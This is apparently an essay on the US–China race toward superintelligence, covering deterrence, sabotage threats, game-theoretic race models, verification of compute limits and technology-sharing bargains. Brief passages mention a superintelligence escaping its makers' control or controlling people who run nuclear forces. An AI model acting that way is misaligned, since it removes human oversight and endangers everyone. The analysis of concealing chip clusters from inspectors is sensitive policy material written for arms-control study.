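The destructiveness of nuclear war does much less to keep the peace if one side expects to be able to win later with little destruction. Suppose two nuclear powers are very patient and equally strong, and a war today would destroy half of everything. Each can expect a quarter of the total from fighting. If one of them will later be certain to win while destroying only a twentieth, it will then concede at most a twentieth, since it could get the rest by fighting. The other does better by fighting now, because a quarter is more than a twentieth. Peace would hold only if a war today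 would destroy at least nine-tenths of the total.

Reputation and punishment also stop working as ways to enforce commitments. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that many commitments hold today because governments deal with each other repeatedly and can expect sanctions if they break their word, but that a country far enough ahead could prevent the others from retaliating.

A rival therefore need not object to the leader's superintelligence in itself. If the leader could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone, the rival would be far better off accepting than risking a nuclear war. But once the leader had superintelligence, nothing could make it keep a guarantee it had given beforehand.

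### Whether AI could provide one

All this is true by definition of any country with a decisive advantage, so the argument matters only if a country could get one. By one estimate, a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of getting one. It might outgrow the rest of the world, invent weapons that nobody else could counter, or neutralise its opponents' nuclear forces. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead might be enough. Once one side has automated AI research, its lead could widen rapidly, because chip production and algorithms still have room to improve many times over. That side could then interfere with its rivals' AI development while building an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

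Fearon, one of the sceptics, argues that a country could escape nuclear deterrence only with a first strike that reliably disarmed its opponent or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand under real conditions. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all.

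The defender can make the attacker's task harder still by using decoys, or by choosing at random where and how to strike back, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop small nuclear devices that agents had already smuggled into the country. Fearon cites North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. It has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and it has not given them up despite American superiority.

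Patell and Guest also think a decisive advantage may be impossible. Its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions, and they cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), among others, on this point. They also report a forthcoming study by Coates, who concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough to provide such an advantage.

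*Against racing to AGI* (2025) instead questions whether anyone could keep the advantage. Rivals can remove much of a lead through operations less ambitious than stealing a whole model. If AI systems improve each other very quickly, the risk is greater that no government controls the result, in which case no country has the advantage.

The sceptics are more convincing about conquest than about other forms of dominance. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but a threat to use them against a country that is merely becoming much richer would be hard to believe. Fearon's countermeasures also take time: a navy can disperse its existing submarines within six months, but it cannot build new ones. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the people who run a nuclear force, a possibility he considers fanciful. A decisive advantage over a rival with a large, well-protected arsenal looks unlikely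 in the near term, but nobody can say much with confidence about a world in which only one country has had superintelligence for several years.

### What leaders believe

A government may attack to prevent something that could never have happened. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI) matter more for deterrence than its actual capabilities.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports on exercises in which RAND asked participants how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that being first would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises cannot show whether this belief made participants more aggressive or whether more hawkish people found it easier to accept.

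Foreign governments may also overestimate how closely American companies work with the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power, according to a study that Patell and Guest quote.

Sarah Kreps, in the RAND volume, sees the main danger in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's progress. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. In bargaining, a faster race shortens the period in which two governments can misjudge each other, but it leaves less time to compensate the declining side. It would therefore help only if uncertainty were the bigger obstacle, which is doubtful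 if either side expects a decisive advantage at the end.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed basing deterrence on the temptation to strike. A state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they imagine China on the verge of a superintelligence that can improve itself. They argue that the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and should expect other governments to reason the same way about American ones.

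This is attractive because it could remove the need for trust. If neither side can reach superintelligence alone, neither has to rely on the other's promises about how it would use it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak because the timing differs. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come earlier, when the dangerous project may look much like ordinary research. Satellites can help analysts estimate a data centre's capacity but not which algorithms it runs, and spying becomes more important as companies keep their best models internal. A rival that acts too early starts a conflict over a project that might have come to nothing, but if it waits too long, it fails to stop the project. Sabotage may also delay the project by only a few months, so the rival would have to keep doing it.

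Threatening to respond in kind may not deter the saboteur either. Mueller points out that a state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI projects in exchange for greater damage to the leader's. A stronger threat might deter the saboteur, but only if it believed the leader could identify who was responsible and would carry out the threat.

Several RAND researchers would rather make attacks pointless. One of their papers, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, recommends "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers". In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads in AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats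 of preventive war.

Dispersing and hardening data centres reduces the gain from attacking them, but it also makes a bid for dominance harder to stop. This protection weakens deterrence if the threat of mutual sabotage discourages such bids, and makes everyone safer if the main danger is that somebody will act on the threat. A leader that hardened its data centres quickly might also give its rival a reason to attack before the work was finished.

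### The race as a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players who repeatedly choose how to treat each other's progress. It starts with a single round in the form of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage in equilibrium.

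Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse. Cooperation, in the form of joint support for nonproliferation, becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that does not do what its makers intend.

The effect of repetition is surprising, since it usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish each other later. It helps much less if an early win can end the contest. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary. Root's equilibrium is also less reassuring than that, because the players carry out the sabotage.

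Another RAND model, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), explains why shared danger changes the result. It assumes two identical countries with the same information. Each chooses between a normal programme and an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country develops AGI first, and the other still gains something by adopting it later.

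Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each is equally likely to come first, but a country that accelerates alone comes first with probability 0.8. If an accelerated programme produces the first AGI, both countries suffer an expected loss, small (2) in one version of the example and large (8) in the other.

| What a country can expect if | Shared loss of 2 | Shared loss of 8 |
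|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Only the other accelerates | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Both accelerate | 5.0 | −1.0 |

With the small loss, each country accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 5.0 instead of 7.0. With the large loss, each prefers the normal pace if it trusts the other to keep to it, but accelerates if it does not. Abraham and her colleagues reach the same general conclusion that when the perceived dangers outweigh the advantage of being first, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

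*The Manhattan Trap* calls the second situation a trust dilemma and argues that superintelligence creates one. The argument relies on two assumptions that supporters of an American race usually share: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a race gives the other side a reason to fight before it loses. Racing also makes the winner more likely to lose control of its system and threatens liberal democracy in the winning country.

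This is an effective reply to anyone who believes in a decisive advantage but expects rivals to watch the leader gain one. It has less force against someone who expects a large but limited advantage, because the prize is then smaller and the rival has less reason for war. *Against racing to AGI* partly addresses this case. After it revises the benefits of winning downwards, a country that races alone gets a payoff of 3, the same as if neither raced.

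*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about what fear of disaster can do. In its account of a nuclear standoff, a country attacks only if the prize is worth at least

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π,

where I is the cost of attacking, π the chance that a first strike succeeds and D the damage if it fails. With I at 1 and π at 0.9, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises the necessary prize from about 12 to about 112, so greater destructiveness deters. In the AGI race, D drops out. A player who waits does not make a catastrophe less likely, because the other side goes ahead and takes the same risk.

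The disagreement is over whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. If it does, both can avoid the shared loss by slowing down. Otherwise, each faces the risk of that loss whether or not it slows down, and may as well try to be first. Common knowledge of the danger therefore helps only when each side can also see, or otherwise has reason to believe, that its rival has slowed down.

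These models mostly treat the players as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the size of the lead and notes that a frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while its rival is tempted to cut corners to catch up. An agreement to slow down may therefore need to offer more to the rival than to the leader. None of the models can be used to estimate how likely sabotage or war is, because their results depend on payoffs that the modeller has to choose.

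### RAND's doubts about preventive war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. It considers the expected shift in power, the effectiveness and drawbacks of different kinds of preventive action, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a rapid change that favours whoever is first for a long time. According to Clark, slow diffusion of AI through the economy and armed forces would reduce the risk because a country that was behind would feel it had time to catch up.

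Both versions find that an attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A leader would attack to preserve its monopoly because it fears its rival will catch up, while a rival would attack to prevent one because it fears being left behind. Both face a decline in relative power, but the leader knows that the technology works and may already be using it to attack more effectively and defend itself against retaliation. The nuclear record fits this to some extent, since most of the governments that seriously considered striking a rival's nuclear programme already had nuclear weapons.

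That finding poses a difficulty for plans to build a commanding lead first and offer terms afterwards, because the leader would make its offer when it had the most to lose from its rival's progress and the best means of stopping that progress by force.

### When a rival would strike

Suppose a rival thinks there is a chance *q* that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it to dominate the rival. A strike would prevent this with probability *s*. Domination would cost the rival L. The strike itself costs *c* and has a probability *e* of escalating into a war that would cost W. Striking is then better than waiting if

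*qs*L > *e*W + *c*.

If L is 100, W is 200, *s* is 0.5, *e* is 0.05 and *c* is 2, the rival strikes when *q* is above 0.24. For *q* to be that high, the rival has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course to get one, and that the leader would use it against the rival. If it considers each of these 60 per cent likely, assuming the earlier ones hold, *q* is about 0.22 and it waits. At 70 per cent each, *q* is about 0.34 and it strikes. Fairly small changes in belief can therefore determine whether the rival strikes, and so can a small change in the expected risk of escalation.

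A trailing state may do better to copy the leader's AI than to attack it. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, collect the results through espionage and rely on being better at using them. Sabotage would then damage the research it hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. They would prefer to strike only if they expected copying to fail, perhaps because the leader had sealed off its best systems and was improving them faster than anyone could imitate them.

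They would also have to conclude that no available agreement was worth signing. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Even a treaty that is not perfectly credible is better than a strike if it reduces the danger enough that the remaining risk is smaller than the risk of escalation.

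All these conditions could hold at once, but a rival would need to be confident about many things that are hard to observe. Covert sabotage requires much less confidence than open war because *c* and *e* are lower, so it is the more likely form of preventive action. Washington may have to make the same calculation if China pulls ahead. CNAS advises American policymakers to rehearse that decision in a scenario exercise.

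A rival could also want to stop the leader's project because it considers the project unsafe, even if it fully trusts the leader's promises. IAPS points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower China as well as the United States, which for China would be no better than American dominance.

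## Limiting AI capability itself, and checking the limits

A rising side can sometimes keep the peace by giving up some of its future power. Chadefaux worked out when this is possible, and noted that states already bargain over fleets, missiles and demilitarised zones.

### Bargaining over power

In his model, two states divide a territory in each of two periods. They also divide a stock of military resources, and a state's share of that stock in one period sets its chance of winning a war in the next. One state proposes a division of both, and the other accepts or fights.

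Chadefaux proves that every equilibrium of this game is peaceful by showing that the proposing state can make an offer both sides prefer to war. It can propose leaving military resources as they are and dividing the territory in proportion to each side's present chance of winning. The other state accepts because it gets what it could expect from fighting, without the losses of a war. The proposer also avoids those losses, so provoking a war is never its best move.

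In the running example, peace holds if the rising side caps its later chance of winning at about 0.83 instead of letting it reach 0.9. But the cap is itself a promise, which a real state could accept and later abandon. Chadefaux's game rules this out because it ends after two periods, leaving no time to rearm. A temporary cap can still keep the peace if it lasts long enough. If each period lasts about five weeks (δ = 0.99) and the rising side stops at 0.75 before going on to 0.9, it would have to delay the rest of the rise for nineteen periods, or about 22 months, and hand over nearly every pie in the meantime.

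How quickly a state could reverse a limit therefore matters as much as how tight the limit is. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of Chadefaux's examples, the United States agreed to a ceiling on its navy even though it had a stronger economy than Britain and had announced a navy "second to none". The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, and a battleship takes years to replace. By contrast, a company that has agreed to stop training larger models still has its chips, staff and data, and could resume the next day.

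### Why AI is hard to give up

Chadefaux also set out conditions under which bargaining over power fails. One is that states cannot hand over some kinds of power, such as morale, experience or knowledge. A government cannot unlearn an algorithm, for example. He argues that such strengths count mostly in combination with material ones, so a state can offset them by giving up more equipment. If a side's strength is the square root of the product of its chips and its algorithms' efficiency, it has to give up half its chips each time that efficiency doubles to keep its strength constant, so a limit on chips alone would have to keep tightening as algorithms improve.

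Third parties make concessions riskier, because a state that weakens itself to reassure one rival also weakens itself against the others. This matters less for AI while the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Domestic politics can also obstruct concessions. When Japan's prime minister signed a naval agreement in 1930, many right-wing politicians and much of the army saw it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. A new government may also drop limits that the old one accepted, just as it may drop the promises of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss.

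For AI, the most important condition is probably that the same resources produce both welfare and power. Chadefaux showed that war can then occur if the two states differ in patience. A rising state keeps the peace by giving up benefits now in return for larger ones later, and an impatient one will refuse. He suggested that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy and a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. China and the United States would be such a pair if the American lead is growing. But this is a weak reason for alarm, because nobody can directly observe a government's patience.

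Even when both sides are equally patient, a limit can destroy more value than war would. In the running example, war would destroy 2.00 of a total of 10. A cap that shrank every later pie by more than 22 per cent would destroy more than that, so at least one side would rather fight. Limiting chips that could help design weapons can also hold back drug design, which uses the same chips, whereas scrapping battleships did not deprive anyone of new medicines.

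Limiting only military uses would avoid most of this loss but would be much harder to check. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Governments would have to choose between broad limits that sacrifice a lot of welfare and narrow ones they cannot yet verify.

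### Chips that could hold a balance

The guarantees in that title are a proposed technology in which each AI chip would carry a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could report what the chip had done or block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie consider several limits that could stop one state from getting too far ahead, some of which don't need the new processors.

| What the states limit | What checking it requires | What it leaves open |
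|---|---|---|
| Inputs to training, such as model size, data and total computation | The proposed processors | Better algorithms, which the side with more chips can find faster |
| Total computing capacity in data centres | Tracking chips from the factory onwards | Better algorithms |
| Measured capabilities of models | Tests that a developer cannot cheat on | Running more copies of a permitted model |
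| Size of armed forces | Mostly ordinary arms-control methods | Cyber operations, persuasion and better strategy |

Each side could also hold a veto, for instance by controlling licences that the other side's chips need to run. Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use such a veto regularly. It would give the lagging side leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology, much as the threat of sabotage might, but with less destruction.

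These chips could help with the commitment problem mainly by making a limit slow to reverse. If they accepted new rules only with the signatures of all or most participating states, no government could quickly drop a cap. A state with its own chip factories could still leave by making unrestricted chips, but that would take time, and the others could respond.

Both blocs would have to trust the chips. Each could supply a processor for every device, which would lock itself if the two processors' outputs did not match, and they could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. But sampling would not protect against a flaw in the shared design. A state that found such a flaw might unlock huge numbers of its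 own chips and then veto the repair.

Aarne and Petrie call guarantees of this kind "a big ask" because the leader has to forgo or share a large advantage and both sides have to agree on which balance to preserve. They expect a leading state to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten other countries' security. A lagging state has reason to press for a balance early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

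### Arming in secret

A limit on AI capability does little good if one side can break it without being detected. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) treat a shift in power as the result of a state's decision to arm. If the state's opponent can observe that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. If not, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

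Suppose that in the running example the two equal sides split every pie evenly, which is worth 5.00 to each, and that one side can secretly prepare the jump to 0.9. If its opponent does not notice, the cheating side collects half of today's pie and can then secure 7.20 in the next period, for a total of 6.98 after discounting. If the opponent notices, it attacks at once, and the cheating side can expect only 4.00. Leaving aside the cost of arming, a side gains by cheating unless the chance of detection is at least about two in three. Giving the potential cheat 55 per cent of every pie lowers that threshold to about one in two, so generous terms can partly make up for poor surveillance.

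Uncertainty about power does not always make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* considers states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that models in which states know these shifts in advance predict too much war. Both sides face that kind of uncertainty, whereas a state that is secretly cheating knows it is cheating and has a reason to lie about it.

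### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why states so often refuse inspections that could overcome secrecy. An inspection that shows whether a state is arming may also show how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements.

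In their model, a deal deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal preserves, which can be used to reward compliance. G is what a state gains by being newly armed instead of caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of arming. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

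In the running example (S = 2.00, G = 3.20), with a small cost of arming (*k* = 0.10), inspectors need only an 8 per cent chance of detection per period if a secret effort succeeds with probability 0.2, but a 49 per cent chance if it succeeds with probability 0.5. Faster AI progress would probably raise λ and so require more intrusive inspection.

Coe and Vaynman found that if inspection carried no military risk, some level of inspection would support a deal no matter how tempting cheating was. Fear of that risk led Iraq to keep obstructing the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing, and the United States invaded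 in 2003. Between the world wars, governments managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces, where checking the limits would have required inspectors.

AI is probably more like armies than warships, because an inspector with enough access to confirm how a company trained a model might also learn its methods, copy the model or find the best place to sabotage the data centre. That could erode the advantage a leader hoped to bargain with.

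One answer is to let inspectors learn only a single agreed fact. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the report of a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, discusses chips that could reliably report properties such as the amount of computation used while keeping other details private. Rivals might develop such tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification research as one of the more suitable areas. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways of checking nuclear agreements, as a precedent.

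### What inspectors could find today

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, separate the task of policing known data centres from those of tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They think governments could police known sites with existing ideas, because as a last resort inspectors can have the power cut. New chips also look manageable, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and another, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. (They assess only what is technically feasible, and leave out legal and political obstacles.)

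Hidden sites are the weak point in checking limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten measure the size of these sites in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, so satellites can usually find it. At 1,000, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, but intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined government might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult.

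Stricter limits on AI training are safer if everyone obeys them, but much easier to break in secret. Some proposed treaties would ban training runs above a ceiling, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations depending on the proposal. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would pass the lowest ceiling in three days but would need about eight years to pass the highest. With 100,000, it would pass the highest in under ten months.

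Research is harder to police than training. A study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips. It would also need people with the relevant skills, of whom there are perhaps only tens of thousands.

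Scher lists 28 measures for checking on such research, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside companies and automated code review. Some are not ready to use. He expects that making the research a crime would by itself cut it to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. His estimate is for research done by people. If AI systems do most of it, inspectors will have to look for copies of software, which are much easier to hide than people.

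### How long the tools and the limits would last

Governments could send inspectors, study satellite images and switch off chips today. Rivals cannot yet rely on more discreet tools, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model. These may need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all, while the American lead over China is a matter of months. An agreement reached before these tools are ready would have to rely on intrusive inspection, or on limits so broad that inspectors could check them by counting chips and cutting power.

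Even a limit that inspectors can check may become harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. The rival begins six months behind and would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level by cheating. After two years of adding chips, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to detect a secret effort and respond, so it needs closer monitoring, which costs more.

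In Gan's example, both countries can gain from the pause until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out the pause from the start. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan uses for several of his numbers, proposes a five-year pause.

Gan treats these figures as illustrations, and his monitoring costs leave out the military risk of letting inspectors in. Including that risk would probably shorten the period. Because the growing stock of chips drives the result, the two countries could relieve much of the pressure by freezing that stock as well. But a freeze on chips would also hold back medicine and the rest of the economy, the drawback most likely to make a government refuse the limit.

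## Trading technology for restraint

As an alternative to limits on both sides, the leader could give its rival useful AI technology in return for the rival staying out of the race for the most powerful systems. In a working draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled this trade to find when both sides would keep to it without an enforcer. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

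### Why the leader cannot always just pay

Suppose the leader pays its rival every year to do no research. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap widens. Eventually the rival is so far behind that it would not resume the race even if the money stopped, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The rival can foresee this and would do better to start racing just before that point. But then the leader would do better to stop paying slightly earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, back to the first. The leader is the rising side, and its promise to pay becomes less credible as its lead grows.

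One large payment at the start has the opposite weakness, because the rival can take the money and keep racing unless a third party controls the funds.

Cash does not always fail. When Stafford and Trager added regular payments to their model, they found cases in which only payments work, as well as cases in which only technology sharing does. Payments unravel when discoveries come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is far away, because the rival can then predict fairly well when the money will stop. If discoveries are rare, a leader that is one discovery away from stopping may still have to pay for years. (They argue the case against a lump sum in words and do not model it.)

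Shared knowledge works differently because it helps the rival keep up. If the leader stops sharing, the rival can resume the race about as far behind as when the deal began, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing.

### The moves and payoffs

Each of two states has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts a certain number of discoveries ahead. In every period:

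1. Each side decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A side that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. With probability φ, it also causes a failure, such as an accident, that costs both sides λ.
3. If a discovery goes beyond what either side already knew, it has a probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The moves then end.
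4. Otherwise, the side that is ahead can give the other as much of its extra knowledge as it likes.

A discovery is worth α per period to a side that has it alone, and α/2 to each side if both have it. A leader that gives one away therefore loses α/2 in every later period. The side that first reaches transformative AI gains τ in every period from then on, and the other side loses κ.

Under the deal, the rival does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, which keeps the gap constant. The leader does not share the final discovery that gives it transformative AI. If the leader fails to share as agreed, or the rival does research, the deal ends permanently and both do whatever they would have done without it, which usually means racing. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger.

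The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The rival gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures, since only one side is experimenting and the technology it passes on is already tested.

### Neither too close nor too far behind

Stafford and Trager illustrate their main result with a numerical example that uses a discount factor of 0.95. A period of research has a 0.4 chance of producing a discovery (ν), and each new discovery has a 0.1 chance of being transformative AI (θ). Failures from one side's research lower each side's expected payoff by 0.25 per period (λφ). A discovery is worth 0.9 per period (α), while winning the race brings 1 per period (τ) and losing it subtracts 4 (κ). Under the deal, the leader needs 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI. If the rival is one discovery behind, it prefers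 to race. If it is two behind, both sides keep the deal. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The table shows how much better off the model predicts each side would be, in total and in today's value, if it kept the deal than if it broke it, given these numbers. The leader's figures apply just after a discovery, when it has to decide whether to share.

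| Gap in discoveries | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Rival's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 | The rival races |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | The deal holds |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 | The leader stops sharing |

A leader that withholds one discovery keeps 0.45 per period forever, worth 9 in total, but must accept a race that it might lose. The risk of losing is serious when the rival is one discovery behind and small when it is three behind. Even at the gap where the deal holds, the leader's gain is less than the cost of one period's research, so a modest error about the gap or the payoffs could break the deal.

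In this example, even a rival that is hopelessly far behind does not give up without a deal, because research benefits it even if it will never win. Each period of research costs the rival 1.25, including the expected damage to itself from its own failures, and yields knowledge worth 3.42 on average. If α were below about 0.33 instead of 0.9, a rival that far behind would drop out. Dropping out is less likely when AI is already commercially valuable.

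A leader may also share technology with a distant rival just to stop it from experimenting and causing failures. In the example, this would require the expected harm from one side's failures to be at least 0.45 per period instead of 0.25. But if basic discoveries are valuable enough, there is no gap at which both sides would keep the deal.

### Why higher stakes can help

If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the deal fails whatever the size of the gap. The rival would readily accept it, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to give anything away.

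But higher stakes also make the rival more eager to race, which changes how far behind it must be for the deal to hold. With κ at 10, the deal holds when the rival is three or four discoveries behind, but no longer when it is two behind. A belief that transformative AI will decide everything therefore does not rule out a trade, but the rival has to be further behind before it will accept.

### If the sides cannot watch each other

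Stafford and Trager also consider secret cheating by each side separately. A rival that does hidden research still receives the leader's technology, so it never falls further behind than it was at the start. But openly using its own discoveries would expose the cheating, as would a failure. For some parameter values, cheating is worthwhile and the leader refuses the deal from the outset. Cheating is not worthwhile if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or if failures are frequent or severe.

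When the leader can hide its discoveries, the rival cannot tell whether a missing transfer means the leader has cheated. The two sides can instead agree on one transfer at fixed intervals. An honest leader with bad luck may then have nothing left to share when a transfer is due, and the deal collapses even though nobody has cheated. Both sides sometimes still prefer this deal to racing, provided that discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their value is moderate, and each discovery has only a small chance of being the breakthrough.

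These results are encouraging because in each version one side has no way of monitoring the other. But neither version covers the case of real rivals, who would both have secrets at the same time. Even the size of the gap may be uncertain. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that revealing rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the example above, learning that the gap is three discoveries instead of two would end the deal.

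### Paying states not to build nuclear weapons

In *Bargaining over the Bomb*, the political scientist William Spaniel says he set out to prove that a strong state could not use concessions to get a weaker one to give up its nuclear programme, because the weaker state would lose its leverage by doing so. He changed his mind after working through the mathematics.

Suppose two states divide a pie of size 1 every year, and each values next year's pie at 0.9 times this year's. The rising side would get 0.30 of each pie without nuclear weapons and 0.50 with them. Building them takes a year and reduces its payoff by 1. If the declining side gives it 0.39 every year, the rising side's discounted total is 3.90. Taking 0.39 this year and building anyway would bring it 3.89, so it does not build. The declining side keeps 0.61 a year, more than the 0.50 it would get if the rising side had nuclear weapons.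 If it went back to giving only 0.30, it would gain 0.09 this year, but the rising side would build and the declining side would lose 0.11 in every later year.

These payments are credible because stopping them would make the other side resume its programme, as with the technology transfers in Stafford and Trager's model. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, found that such deals occur when weapons are cheap enough for the rising side to credibly threaten to build them and the declining side cannot credibly threaten preventive war. If the declining side could make that threat, it could stop the programme without paying. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) points out that a state can even benefit from weapons being expensive, because its opponent would rather threaten an attack than pay off a state that could gain too much power too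 cheaply.

The deal holds only if the rising side remains able to build. In the numerical example, if that side expects to lose both this ability and its concessions after two rounds of concessions, staying unarmed is worth only 3.17 to it, so it builds at once. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, applies this to the Soviet bomb. After the Second World War, the United States was too exhausted to threaten preventive war credibly, but Moscow feared that the United States would be able to do so later. The Soviet Union therefore had a temporary opportunity to build and no reason to trust that a deal would last once that opportunity had passed.

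A rival in AI is in a similar position if the leader pays it in cash. Its ability to resume the race declines as the leader advances, whereas a state may remain able to build a well-understood weapon for decades. Spaniel's argument therefore supports paying an AI rival only if something other than the cash keeps the rival close enough to catch up.

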